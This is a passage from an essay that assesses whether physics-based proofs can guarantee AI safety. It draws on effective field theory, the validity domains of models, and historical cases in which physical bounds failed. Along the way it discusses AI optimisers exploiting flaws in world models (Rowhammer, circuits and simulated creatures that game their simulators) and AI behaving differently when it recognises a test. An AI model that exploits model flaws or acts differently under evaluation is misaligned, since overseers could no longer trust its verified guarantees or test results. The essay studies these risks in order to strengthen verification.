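$$V=\tfrac12m^2\phi^2+c_3\Lambda\phi^3+c_4\phi^4+\frac{c_5}{\Lambda}\phi^5+\frac{c_6}{\Lambda^2}\phi^6+\cdots$$

All the terms must have the same units, which fixes the power of $\Lambda$ in each. The $c$'s are pure numbers. If they are all around 1, the fifth-power term is smaller than the fourth-power term by a factor of about $\phi/\Lambda$, and the sixth-power term by $(\phi/\Lambda)^2$. Chemistry involves energies of around 10 electronvolts (eV), where one electronvolt is the energy an electron gains by moving through a potential difference of one volt. With a cutoff of $10^{11}$ eV, the two factors are $10^{-10}$ and $10^{-20}$.

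This limits the effect of undiscovered physics, which is what we need where there are no data. The limit depends on the $c$'s being around 1. Physicists expect this and call the expectation naturalness. It holds in theories where they can calculate the $c$'s, but it is not a theorem. The mass of the Higgs boson and the energy of empty space are both far smaller than similar reasoning suggests. Carroll therefore also cites experiments that limit the extra terms directly.

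The framework itself assumes quantum mechanics, relativity and locality. Locality roughly means that widely separated events don't affect each other. The physicist Steven Weinberg argued that any deeper theory with these properties will look like a quantum field theory at low energies, if it contains particles at those energies. He called this a "folk theorem" because nobody has proved it rigorously.

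What counts is the energy with which individual particles meet, not the total energy of an object. The table gives Carroll's figures.

| Process or limit | Energy per particle, in eV |
|---|---|
| Motion of a proton in a speeding bullet | 0.01 |
| Bond between two carbon atoms | 3.6 |
| Fusion of deuterium and tritium | $1.8\times10^{7}$ |
| Generous ceiling for everyday life | $10^{9}$ |
| Energy that accelerators have explored thoroughly | $10^{11}$ |

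According to *Naturalness as a reasonable scientific principle in fundamental physics* (2019), experiments have found no departure from the Standard Model up to about $10^{11}$ eV, but particle physicists are practically certain that it fails at some higher energy. The energies of everyday life are a hundred times lower than the tested limit.

### Why a hidden particle would have shown up

The Core Theory could also be missing a particle. Suppose that an unknown particle X affects ordinary matter by bouncing off electrons. Crossing symmetry, a property of quantum field theory, relates this collision to one in which an electron and its antiparticle, the positron, annihilate and produce an X and an anti-X. Physicists can get the second collision from the first by drawing the first as a diagram with time running from left to right, turning the diagram through 90 degrees, and reading any particle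 that now travels backwards in time as an antiparticle.

If X interacts with electrons strongly enough to matter in everyday life, then colliding electrons with positrons should create it, given enough energy, because the same mathematics describes both processes.

Detectors could measure X's effect on another particle, even though they would not register X directly. The Z boson is a heavy particle that decays almost at once, and it decays faster if it has more kinds of particle to decay into. Physicists at CERN's Large Electron–Positron Collider expressed its decay rate as a number of kinds of neutrino and got 2.9840 ± 0.0082, compared with three known kinds. Carroll concludes that no unknown particle with less than half the Z's mass interacts with ordinary matter as strongly as neutrinos do. Even neutrinos interact so rarely that, of the roughly $10^{21}$ that pass through a person in a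 lifetime, about one hits an atom.

Accelerators might be unable to produce a heavier particle. But astronomers know roughly how much dark matter there is, and the total mass of any unknown stable particles can't exceed that amount. If each particle has a mass equivalent to $10^{11}$ eV, this allows about three per litre of space, which seems far too few to make a difference.

Very light particles could instead combine to produce a force that acts over a distance, as gravity does. Laboratory measurements limit any such force to less than a thousandth the strength of gravity at ranges of a millimetre or more. At a micrometre, a force a billion times stronger than gravity is still possible, but it would be only $10^{-27}$ times as strong as electromagnetism.

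Crossing symmetry ties the untested process to one that accelerators have tested. That makes this argument much better than the one physicists had for mirror symmetry before 1956, when they had extended the symmetry to a force on which nobody had tested it.

Carroll accepts that the argument is not a proof and lists some loopholes. The one most relevant to new technology is a force that depends on how particles are arranged. Such a force would violate locality. It might be present in a brain but absent from a cantaloupe made of the same particles, and experiments on a few particles at a time would not detect it. Carroll knows of no careful investigation of this possibility, but sees little reason to suspect that such a force exists.

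Adlam (2024), in *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism*, questions the related assumption that the behaviour of large things always depends on the behaviour of small ones. The mathematics linking the two scales mostly works in both directions, so Adlam thinks quantum field theory allows alternatives. For now this is a technical possibility that no experiment supports, and it only slightly weakens Carroll's case.

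### The safety argument built on known physics

A guarantee based on fundamental physics needs four premises:

1. The physical theories are accurate within some domain.
2. The AI system and its effects stay inside that domain.
3. The world model is a sound abstraction of those theories.
4. People know the initial and boundary conditions well enough.

If all four premises are true, anything the verifier proves about the world model is also true of the world. Carroll's argument supports the accuracy of the theories well, but the other three premises need separate evidence.

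### Staying inside the domain

Dalrymple and colleagues handle the second premise with the domain condition, under which the safety specification requires the system to stay inside the model's domain. The verifier must then use the model to prove that the system stays where the model is valid. This looks circular, because the proof would be worthless if the system had already left that domain.

In many cases, using a model to show that a system stays within the conditions where the model is sound isn't circular, for the same reason that the proof about the strains in a steel building wasn't. Let $D$ be the set of those conditions. Suppose the system starts inside $D$ and every outcome the model allows stays inside $D$ with a margin to spare. To leave $D$, the real system would first have to cross that margin while the model is still sound, and the model rules that out. The system therefore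 never leaves $D$.

The reasoning requires the state to change gradually, so that it cannot jump over the margin. It also requires evidence for the edge of $D$ that doesn't come from the model.

Hardware can make the second requirement easy to meet. Suppose the cooling law for the water-cooled machine part is sound as long as the water doesn't boil. A switch cuts the power within ten seconds of the part's average temperature reaching 80 °C. At 50 kilowatts, conservation of energy limits the heating to one degree per second, so the average never exceeds 90 °C. This proof isn't circular, because it relies on energy conservation and bench tests of the switch, and would hold even if the cooling law were wrong. A real design would also need to deal with hot spots.

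The condition becomes circular when the edge of $D$ depends on something the model leaves out. Suppose an AI runs a chemical plant, and the world model contains 200 known reactions. The specification requires that no other reaction occur. The verifier proves this immediately because no other reaction can occur in the model, and it would produce the same proof even if an unlisted reaction were about to destroy the plant.

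The Core Theory's domain condition is mostly of the harmless kind. The theory describes the energy of individual particles, and accelerators provide independent evidence of how high that energy can go with the theory still holding. Omohundro suggests using current physics to calculate how much time and energy an AI would need to leave the domain, for example by making a black hole. Current physics is valid for this calculation because the AI would have to start with equipment that works inside the domain.

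A cap on total energy would not be enough, however, because $10^{11}$ eV is only 16 billionths of a joule, far less than it takes to press a key. The protection comes from how hard it is to give that much energy to a single particle. The Large Hadron Collider does it with a ring 27 kilometres long, which would be hard to build in secret. But a proof would have to cover every possible accelerator, and physicists have already used waves in plasma to give electrons nearly $10^{10}$ eV over about 30 centimetres.

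The wording of the condition also needs care. In an online discussion with Omohundro, one commenter objected that cosmic rays exceed the limit all the time. Omohundro replied that most have between $10^6$ and $10^9$ eV, but acknowledged that one detected in 1991 had $3.2\times10^{20}$ eV. If a proton with energy $E$ hits a proton at rest, whose mass is equivalent to $m = 9.4\times10^8$ eV, the energy available in the collision is about

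$$\sqrt{2Em}=\sqrt{2\times3.2\times10^{20}\times9.4\times10^{8}}\approx8\times10^{14}\text{ eV},$$

or some 60 times what the Large Hadron Collider achieves. A specification that banned all such collisions would be false before anyone switched the AI on. It would have to ban *causing* them, and the world model would have to allow for the natural ones. It would also stop an AI from running a new particle collider, since physicists build colliders partly to leave the tested domain.

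### Known laws with unknown consequences

People disagree more about the premise that the world model is a sound abstraction. In 2024 Andrew Dickson, who doubts that formal verification can protect against the main AI threats, argued that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Omohundro replied that we do have a complete formal understanding of the fundamental laws, and cited Carroll.

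A commenter then offered to bet, at high odds, that at least one everyday experience depends on physics we don't understand. The commenter argued that nobody can calculate what the Standard Model predicts for turbulence or an ordinary manufacturing process, so nobody would know if either conflicted with the model.

Another commenter defended Carroll, using freezing water as an example. The sceptic replied that someone who knew quantum field theory perfectly but had never seen water freeze could not work out that it forms unfamiliar solids, such as ice VII, under pressure.

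The defender answered that an unlimited computer could calculate the right freezing point from the Standard Model with no adjustments. Two very different methods of measuring the strength of electromagnetism agree to one part in a hundred million, like measuring the distance from Boston to San Francisco twice and getting answers 4 centimetres apart. Predictions for helium atoms are accurate to a few parts per million. It would be very hard to invent new physics that changed how water freezes without contradicting these results.

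Both seem to be right, because they are talking about different kinds of ignorance. An unknown law would make the Core Theory's equations wrong, while an unknown consequence follows from the correct equations but nobody has worked it out. Discover's *the effective field theory of everyday life revisited* makes this distinction using superconductivity and cancer, saying that failing to understand them doesn't cast doubt on everything else we know. Carroll similarly says that knowing about particles doesn't help much with psychology or economics.

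Knowing that an effect comes from ordinary electromagnetism rather than a new force should reassure a verifier less than it reassures a physicist, because if a world model leaves out the effect, its error is the same size either way.

Deriving the consequences of known physical laws takes an enormous amount of computation. The exact quantum state of $n$ two-state particles takes $2^n$ numbers to write down. For 300 particles, that is about $2\times10^{90}$ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Physicists therefore work in layers, using quarks to explain nuclei, nuclei and electrons to explain atoms, and atoms to explain materials. Dalrymple and colleagues propose building world models from modules in a similar way to reduce computation.

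The commenter who defended Carroll thinks these layers are trustworthy because physicists know what they leave out at each step and can calculate more precisely when they need to. The sceptic thinks the approximations are specific to each application, and that people usually find them by looking at data from the higher layer. Even if the defender is right, a sound abstraction needs a proved limit on the error at every layer, not just good approximations.

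One of the defender's own examples shows that a careful calculation from known laws can be consistently wrong. For decades, the main practical way to calculate a semiconductor's band gap (the energy that frees an electron to carry current) from quantum theory gave answers that were too small. The defender reasonably takes this as a sign of honesty, since researchers who were adjusting their methods to fit the data would have removed the error. But people found the error by measuring band gaps, which they couldn't have done for a material that nobody had made.

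Omohundro points out that a proof doesn't always require a simulation. For example, we can prove that the energy of a frictionless mass on a spring stays constant forever without simulating its motion. Such proofs work well for conserved quantities, although their bounds are often loose. Another commenter doubted that such shortcuts exist for brains or large neural networks. Omohundro agreed that their behaviour is hard to predict in detail, and would instead constrain what they can do.

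Omohundro's other main example is bridges. Engineers design them using equations, tables of material properties and known ranges of validity, and the bridges very rarely fall down. A computer could check that an AI's design follows the same rules. The sceptic replied that it would be easy to design a bridge that follows all the rules and still collapses. The rules have a good record partly because the people using them want the bridge to stand.

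This seems the most serious problem with the third premise. Experience shows that a coarse model works for the arrangements people have chosen, but an AI may search for arrangements where the model fails. Omohundro gives the example of Rowhammer, an effect in computer memory. In the digital model of a memory chip, reading one cell never changes another, but in real chips, repeatedly reading the same cells can flip nearby bits through known physics. Attackers have used this to extract cryptographic keys.

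### Facts that physics does not contain

Even a perfect derivation would need a description of the starting conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote about toxicity. The Core Theory includes the laws that govern how a drug acts on a cell, but whether the drug harms a person depends on what that person's cells contain, which results from evolution and individual history. For example, some malaria drugs destroy red blood cells in people with an inherited enzyme deficiency, and nobody could deduce from quantum theory that such people exist.

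They propose inferring these facts from observations and using sets of probability distributions to allow for the remaining uncertainty. Dickson complains that they leave the matter in a footnote, although collecting such data is often the hardest and most expensive part of building a model. Researchers at Google needed 1.4 petabytes to map about a millionth of a human brain, so a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes at that rate. One of the most advanced simulations by 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, while a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells.

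Ammann's general reply, that a model must be sound but need not be precise, applies to starting conditions too. A range of starting conditions is enough to show that some quantity stays below a limit. This is a good answer for the machine part, where a range of water temperatures is easy to measure and defend. It is less convincing for drugs, because the range has to include every variant of every relevant protein in everyone who might take the drug. Only data on people can show that the range is wide enough, so the guarantee again depends on observations. Ranges are also less useful in chaotic systems, where small differences grow quickly.

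### An AI that is good at physics

In early 2025, Ammann also limited the approach to AI that is too dangerous to deal with directly but "not capable enough to discover and exploit new physical principles in silico", that is, by computation alone. Omohundro is more willing to consider stronger systems and thinks superintelligent AI may well discover a theory of everything, so people should be able to update their safety infrastructure with new physics. Ideally, that infrastructure would also detect attempts to push it outside the domain where its models hold.

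The restriction may matter less for new laws than it appears to. The experimental limits that Carroll cites apply no matter how intelligent the investigator is. An AI might guess the correct theory of quantum gravity, but in everyday conditions that theory would have to make almost the same predictions as the Core Theory, so it would give the AI little to exploit. The AI also couldn't tell by computation alone which of several theories that fit the existing data was true.

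The history of technology supports the same conclusion. Carroll suggests that the pion, a particle found in 1947, was arguably the last discovery in fundamental physics to have a technological use. Later inventions, including quantum computers, use particles and forces that physicists already knew about.

An AI can, however, find many unknown consequences of known laws by mathematics. In the Navier–Stokes result of September 2026, for example, the AI found a way to push the equations outside their domain without using any new law. The resulting flow is probably too contrived to be dangerous, but an AI could search in a similar way for places where a coarse world model goes wrong. If "new physical principles" includes effects like Rowhammer, it would be unwise to assume that the best current systems are below Ammann's limit.

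Even on the narrower reading, someone has to show that a given AI is below the limit. A proof about the physical world can't do this, so developers would have to test what the AI can do. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that such tests cannot rule out that the AI recognises them and behaves differently while being tested, which is one of their main reasons for wanting guarantees.

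## How missing mechanisms and new technology have broken physical bounds

A bound derived from physical laws can fail even if physicists know every law that matters in everyday life. Whoever derives it may overlook a source of energy or trust a closure in conditions where nobody has tested it. Careful people, including Lord Kelvin, have made both mistakes.

### Kelvin's age for the Earth

In 1862 William Thomson, in *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth*, used underground temperatures to work out when the planet had solidified. (He took the title Lord Kelvin in 1892, and most people know him by that name.) Rock gets hotter with depth, so heat must be flowing outwards. Kelvin assumed that the Earth began as a uniformly hot solid with a cold surface and that heat has escaped by conduction ever since. The cold outer layer thickens over time, so the temperature rises less steeply with depth as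 the planet ages. If $V$ is the starting temperature above that of the surface, $\kappa$ measures how fast heat spreads through rock and $G$ is the rise in temperature per metre of depth today, then

$$G=\frac{V}{\sqrt{\pi\kappa t}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad t=\frac{V^2}{\pi\kappa G^2}.$$

In metric units, Kelvin used about 3,900 °C for $V$, 37 square metres per year for $\kappa$ and 36 °C per kilometre for $G$. These give an age of roughly 100 million years. He knew that $G$ varied from place to place and admitted that he was "very ignorant" of how heat affects the properties of rock. So he gave wide limits of 20 million and 400 million years.

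The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, 11 times Kelvin's upper limit. American Scientist (2007) explains why adding radioactivity to his calculation would hardly change his answer, even though his ignorance of it is the usual explanation for the error. Radioactive decay produces about half the heat now leaving the planet, but it is spread through 2,900 kilometres of mantle. In 100 million years, conduction can bring heat to the surface only from the outer 100 kilometres or so, about 5% of the mantle's volume.

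### Perry's objection

John Perry, an engineer who had once been Kelvin's assistant, found the mistake in 1894. He tried to persuade Kelvin privately, failed, and published his argument in *Nature* in 1895. Perry accepted conservation of energy and Kelvin's arithmetic, but he objected to the closure, the assumption that heat moves through the whole Earth by conduction, equally easily at every depth. If the deep interior can flow, even very slowly, convection keeps bringing heat up to a thin solid outer layer, and the temperature near the surface keeps rising steeply with depth for far longer than conduction alone would allow.

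A simplified version of his model needs only an energy balance. Suppose that the Earth has radius $R$, that its interior is well mixed at a temperature $T$ above the surface, and that the lid has thickness $\ell$. The heat escaping through each square metre is proportional to $T/\ell$, and the heat stored beneath each square metre is proportional to $TR/3$, because a sphere's volume is $R/3$ times its surface area. Therefore

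$$\frac{dT}{dt}=-\frac{3\kappa}{R\,\ell}\,T.$$

With a lid of 50 kilometres and Kelvin's value of $\kappa$, the interior temperature takes about 2.9 billion years to fall to 37% of its starting value. If the interior starts at 3,900 °C, the temperature in the lid initially rises with depth by 78 °C per kilometre. This gradient falls to Kelvin's 36 °C per kilometre after about 2.2 billion years. Changing the closure therefore raises the estimated age of the Earth more than 20-fold, with the same law, starting temperature and measurements. American Scientist reports that Perry's model fits ages of up to 2 or 3 billion years, and that modern computer calculations of convection confirm his reasoning.

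Kelvin had evidence for a solid interior from studies of tides in the solid Earth, which showed that at least the outer 1,500 kilometres were as rigid as steel. But a tide pushes on rock for hours, whereas convection takes millions of years. Kelvin himself liked to demonstrate how much the duration of a force can matter by putting bullets on top of a layer of shoemaker's wax and corks underneath. The wax seemed solid, but within a year the bullets had sunk through it and the corks had risen. Perry reminded him of this demonstration. In the terms used earlier for closures, the duration of the force belonged in $s$, the list of conditions that matter, and the tidal studies covered only very short durations.

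Perry had also suggested that hot rock might conduct heat better than cold rock. According to Scientific American's *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*, Kelvin replied with new measurements that didn't support the idea. This was a fair reply about one possible mechanism, but it didn't rule out convection.

Conservation of energy could have given Kelvin a limit that held. If the Earth has never lost heat more slowly than it does now, and has no other source of heat, then its age is at most the heat it started with divided by the present rate of loss:

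$$t\le\frac{VR}{3\kappa G}\approx 6\text{ billion years}.$$

This limit doesn't depend on how heat moves inside the planet. Kelvin's closure tightened it to 400 million years, and the planet's true age lies between the two limits. The looser limit would have been much less useful against geologists who wanted unlimited time, but it would still have excluded the 10 billion years that one of them was willing to accept.

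### Kelvin's age for the Sun

Kelvin also calculated how long the Sun could have been shining. The best source of energy he knew was gravity, which heats gas as it falls together to form a star. Using modern values for the Sun's mass $M$ and radius $R$, and with $G$ now standing for the gravitational constant, that energy is roughly

$$\frac{GM^2}{R}\approx3.8\times10^{41}\text{ joules},$$

enough for about 30 million years at the Sun's present brightness. Thomson, in *Popular Lectures and Addresses*, allowed for a denser centre and concluded that the Sun had probably not lit the Earth for 100 million years, and "almost certain[ly]" not for 500 million.

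The Sun has lit the Earth for about 4.5 billion years, at least nine times the higher limit. Energy conservation held, but the list of energy stores left out nuclear energy. Fusing hydrogen equal to a tenth of the Sun's mass releases enough energy to keep the Sun shining for about 10 billion years. Nobody in the 1860s could have named this source, because radioactivity was discovered more than thirty years later. Kelvin allowed for "sources now unknown to us" in his forecast of how long the Sun would last, but his limits on its past depended on the same condition.

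Kelvin's estimates of the ages of the Earth and the Sun seemed to support each other, which, as American Scientist points out, must have made him more confident in both. But neither calculation measured age, and their agreement was largely a coincidence, since the two were wrong for different reasons.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The test, Castle Bravo, released energy equivalent to 15 million tons (15 megatons) of TNT. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* says scientists had predicted 6 to 7 megatons, and Brookings' *Castle Bravo* puts the prediction at 5 to 6.

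The bomb used a new solid fuel that contained lithium. About 40% of the lithium was lithium-6. When lithium-6 absorbs a neutron, it produces tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The designers treated the rest, lithium-7, as nearly inert. But the fast neutrons from fusion can also break up lithium-7 and produce tritium. This extra reaction was consistent with physical law but missing from the calculation, like the unlisted reaction in the imaginary chemical plant. Unlike Kelvin's missing source, it could in principle have been found beforehand by firing fast neutrons at lithium-7 in a laboratory and measuring what came out.

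Sources disagree about whether the explosion broke a bound or only a best estimate. Nuclear Weapon Archive (2006) gives a predicted range of 4 to 8 megatons, which would make the result almost double the supposed maximum. But the official history, *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), reports that the designers sent a telegram on 18 February 1954 that put the maximum possible yield at about 15 megatons. They did not expect that much but said that safety planning should allow for it. This account seems more reliable because it rests on a dated document.

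The higher figure probably mattered, because the task force used the maximum yield to decide how to protect people and the most probable yield to decide how to protect equipment. William Ogle, who led its scientific group, was even more cautious. In December 1953 he told planners to set aircraft distances using his own upper limit, which was above 15 megatons. Kunkle and Ristvet think this may have prevented immediate deaths.

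Even so, fallout overexposed about 665 people on nearby islands. The task force had marked out a wedge 30 degrees wide and 500 miles long where harmful fallout might land, and its rules did not allow inhabited islands inside it. The winds at important heights differed from the forecast by about 10 degrees, within the normal forecasting error but in the wrong direction. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the islands would have been contaminated even without the unexpected yield, which many people blame, since a 7-megaton test a few weeks later produced a cloud of similar height and width. A correct limit on the explosion's energy could not protect people from fallout, which depended on the wind and on how much coral the explosion threw into the air.

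### Circuits that worked outside the circuit diagram

Kelvin and the bomb designers chose what to calculate. In the 1990s, engineers began letting computers search for designs, and some of the resulting designs used physical effects that the engineers had left out of their models.

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a chip with small logic cells that a computer could rewire. The circuit had to tell a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000, using only 100 cells and no clock. This is hard because each cell reacts in a few billionths of a second, about 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat. The computer began with 50 random designs, each a string of 1,800 bits. It loaded every design onto the real chip, measured how well it worked, and bred the next generation from the better ones. The output looked perfect after about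 4,100 generations.

Thompson then held cells at a constant value, one after another, to find out which ones the circuit needed, and found 32. Some of these had no wired path to the output, so according to the circuit diagram they could not affect it. Yet holding one of them constant badly damaged the circuit's performance. Thompson suggested that these cells were influencing their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields.

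The digital model of a chip treats each cell as a switch that is on or off and affects others only through wires. This abstraction is very good for ordinary chips because human designers follow rules that keep it accurate, such as using a clock to give every signal time to settle. Thompson deliberately dropped those rules, so no one had shown that the model was sound for the circuits his search could try.

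In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell describe evolving circuits on a board with ten transistors. The goal was an oscillator, a circuit whose voltage rises and falls regularly, in this case 25,000 times per second. Half of the 20 runs succeeded. In some of the others, the circuit became a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers and amplified them, using the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. These circuits scored highly because the signals stayed steady for the two thousandths of a second that each measurement lasted.

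Some of the successful circuits also depended on their surroundings. One kind stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Others, in earlier experiments, worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because current flowed through it. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones could change the frequency by up to 30%.

Engineers already knew about stray fields and leaky instruments, so they could have predicted this sort of failure in general terms, but predicting the particular effect was much harder. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance the researchers expected still failed to oscillate. Once they knew the oscilloscope mattered, they added it to a simulation as a simple resistance, and the simulated circuit worked.

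### Creatures that gained energy from rounding time

A search can also exploit something that exists in the model but not in the world. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) collects examples, including one from Karl Sims, a computer scientist who evolved simulated creatures that could walk and swim. Some of the swimmers evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, which built up errors in the simulated physics and gave them free energy and impossible speeds.

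A mass on a spring shows where such energy can come from. The simplest simulators move time forward in steps of length $h$ and assume that speed and force stay constant during each step. If the mass should vibrate with angular frequency $\omega$, its position $x$ and speed $v$ become

$$x'=x+hv,\qquad v'=v-h\omega^2x.$$

The energy per kilogram is $E=\tfrac12v^2+\tfrac12\omega^2x^2$. Substituting the new position and speed gives

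$$E'=(1+h^2\omega^2)\,E.$$

The true energy is constant, but the simulated energy grows at every step. For a slow movement with $h\omega=0.01$, it grows by only 1% over 100 steps, which nobody would notice in an ordinary animation. For a movement 100 times as fast, the simulated energy doubles at every step. A creature rewarded for speed therefore does better by twitching faster.

The simulated equations conserve energy but the simulator did not, so a proof about the equations would not apply to it. A residual-based certificate measures this gap between the equations and the simulator. Here, adding up the energy after each step would have exposed the problem.

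### Why a search finds the errors

An optimiser can find a model's mistakes without searching for them, because it picks the plan with the best predicted result. A plan can look good because it is good or because the model overrates it, and both are probably true of the plan it picks.

Suppose that many plans are equally good in reality, and that the model's score for each one is off by an independent random amount. These errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one point. For a plan picked at random, the expected overestimate is zero. For the plan with the best score, it grows with the number of plans compared:

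| Plans compared | Expected overestimate for the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 10 | 1.5 points |
| 1,000 | 3.2 points |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 points |

The model is the same in every row, and so is its average error. Only the amount of searching has changed.

This problem can be much worse than a bell curve suggests, because real models can have isolated flaws that cause very large errors. Suppose a simulator predicts a robot's energy correctly for 999,999 plans out of a million, but in the remaining one it credits the robot with 1,000 joules it doesn't have. The simulator's average error is a thousandth of a joule, and a tester who tries 1,000 plans at random has a 0.1% chance of finding the flaw. But an optimiser that compares all million plans and picks the one with the highest predicted energy will choose the flawed plan, unless another plan's true energy is more than 1,000 joules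 higher than the flawed plan's.

Average error on typical cases therefore understates the risk, and does so more as the optimiser gets stronger. A worst-case bound holds however hard the system searches. If the error is at most 5 joules for *every* plan the system could choose, it is at most 5 joules for the plan it does choose. But the bound must also cover strange plans, which are the least likely to have any data.

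Testing the winning plan in the real world helps, because a plan that exploits a flaw in the simulator will usually fail the test. But Thompson's and Layzell's circuits had all passed real tests. Those tests took place in one laboratory, with the soldering iron switched on, so they didn't show how the circuits would behave elsewhere. Bird and Layzell note that restricting the search would make such circuits easier to understand but would exclude unconventional designs that might work better. For a safety guarantee, that tradeoff seems worthwhile. An AI whose designs must follow the usual rules for chips can't exploit an unknown coupling as easily, and engineers have much better evidence for the digital model when those rules hold.

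### A bound that held

In 1942, physicists planning the first atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Edward Teller pointed out that the explosion could heat nitrogen enough for its nuclei to fuse, and that the energy released might heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction across the planet. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, write that Hans Bethe, who led the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated the probability as very low. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse before the first test in July 1945.

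A year later, Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote a report on the question. They compared how fast the hot air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy by radiation. If the losses are always greater, the fire goes out. They defined the safety factor as

$$\text{safety factor}=\frac{\text{rate of energy loss}}{\text{rate of energy gain}},$$

which has to stay above 1 at every temperature.

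The gain depended on the unmeasured fusion rate, so they chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. In the more pessimistic of two versions, nitrogen nuclei had the same high chance of reacting at every energy, even energies at which their electric repulsion would nearly always keep them apart. They also assumed that each reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts and that all of it stayed in the air as heat. They counted as losses the X-rays that hot electrons emit, which escape because air is transparent to X-rays.

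With these assumptions, the losses were greater than the gains at every temperature, though not always by a large margin. In their abstract, quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, they called it disquieting that the safety factor fell to about 1.6 as the temperature rose. It fell that low at around 100 billion degrees. According to Wiescher and Langanke, nuclear explosions heat the air to a few million degrees.

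A factor of 1.6 is stronger than it sounds beside Kelvin's elevenfold error, because Teller's group had already pushed the most important unknown close to its worst value, whereas Kelvin's limits came from plausible values. Teller's group also left out the energy that hot electrons lose to light scattering off them. In a fireball large enough to trap much of its heat, this loss would help put the fire out.

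"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" left open a distant possibility that the air could burn in some less simple way. It called further work highly desirable because the argument was complicated and good experiments were lacking. It also warned that even a reaction that died out after a few hundred metres might cause worldwide damage through shock and radioactive contamination, which its conclusion about ignition didn't rule out.

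In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how readily nuclei such as nitrogen fuse. Fusion turned out to be less likely than the 1946 report had assumed, so the bound was safer than it had looked. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood calculated what it would take to ignite the oceans. The water would need about 20 times as much deuterium, the heavy hydrogen present in small amounts in all water, and even then igniting it would take an explosion of 20 million megatons.

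Hans Bethe (1946, reposted 2020) offered a simpler check. The material around an atomic bomb is much cooler than the centre of an ordinary star, where the temperature is about 20 million degrees, so nuclear reactions in it should be less frequent than in the star. The Sun has taken billions of years to burn part of its fuel. The comparison supplied some data for a question that had none, but the materials and densities differ, so a separate argument is needed to account for those differences.

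Los Alamos produced both this bound and the bad prediction for Castle Bravo. For the bound, in 1946, its physicists used a deliberately too-high value for a reaction rate that had not been measured. The designers' best estimate for Castle Bravo in effect set the rate of the lithium-7 reaction close to zero.

### Which premise failed

| Case | What failed | Size of the error | Who could have known |
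|---|---|---|---|
| Age of the Earth | Closure: heat moves only by conduction | True age 11 times the upper limit | Perry, using existing physics |
| Age of the Sun | List of stores: nuclear energy missing | At least 9 times the "almost certain" limit | Nobody could have named the source |
| Castle Bravo | List of stores: lithium-7 missing | 2 to 3 times the best estimate | A laboratory with fast neutrons |
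| Evolved circuits | Abstraction: cells interact only through wires | Supposedly irrelevant cells were essential | Engineers, in general terms |
| Simulated creatures | Abstraction: time steps too coarse | Grows without limit | Anyone who added up the energy |
| Igniting the atmosphere | Nothing | Bound held | – |

Conservation of energy held in all of these cases. A law can turn out to be false, as mirror symmetry did for the weak force, but the other premises have been much easier to get wrong. Some failures also fit more than one category. Kelvin's closure failed because he applied it over millions of years when the evidence for a rigid Earth covered only hours, so it was also a domain failure. The Navier–Stokes blow-up is a purer example of a domain failure.

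The labels are useful because each problem has a different remedy. An engineer can replace a closure with the worst relation that physics allows, as the 1946 report did for fusion. An engineer can protect an abstraction by allowing only designs for which it has been tested. Missing stores are harder to guard against, because an engineer can't put a worst-case value on a reaction that isn't on the list.

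These cases don't show how often bounds fail. Kelvin's age estimates are famous because they were wrong and he was eminent, while historians don't write about the many energy calculations that turned out to be right. The stories about evolved creatures are anecdotes, chosen partly because they are funny. Two of the six cases come from one physicist and two from one laboratory.

The selection of cases also hides some failures. Scientists discovered Kelvin's error because they later found a way to date rocks. A bound on a quantity that nobody ever measures can be wrong without anyone noticing. If the air had caught fire in 1945, nobody would have survived to record the failure. The atmosphere's survival is therefore weaker evidence for the physicists' reasoning than it seems. The measurements at Oak Ridge are better evidence because they tested the assumption on which the safety factor depended.

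## Allowing for the chance that the premises are false

The historical cases show that the premises of a physical argument can be false, but not how often they are. Anyone relying on a proof needs at least a rough estimate of how often, because the chance of a false premise may be far larger than the probability calculated in the proof.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express the problem as a formula. A calculation gives only $p$, the probability of catastrophe *if* the argument for safety is sound. The risk that people care about is

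$$r=(1-q)\,p+q\,h,$$

where $q$ is the chance that the argument is flawed and $h$ is the chance of catastrophe if it is.

Suppose a verifier proves that the probability of harm is at most $10^{-9}$ if its premises are true. Suppose also that there is a $10^{-3}$ chance that a premise is false, and a $10^{-2}$ chance of harm in that case. Then

$$r\le0.999\times10^{-9}+10^{-3}\times10^{-2}\approx10^{-5}.$$

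The total is about $10^{-5}$, ten thousand times the proved figure. Tightening the proof to $10^{-12}$ would barely change that total, but halving the chance of a false premise would halve it.

The $10^{-2}$ may be reasonable for an ordinary machine, since most modelling mistakes do no damage. It could be much too low for an AI that compares many plans, because a search tends to pick plans that the model overrates. If a false premise always led to harm, the total would be $10^{-3}$.

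Ord and colleagues accept that extra uncertainty could just as well lower a moderate risk estimate as raise it, but an estimate of $10^{-9}$ has almost no room to fall, so nearly any correction is upwards. They also address the objection that their argument would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They answer that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it. That answer helps less with a powerful AI, for which people can describe plenty of mechanisms.

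### Where a figure of one in a thousand could come from

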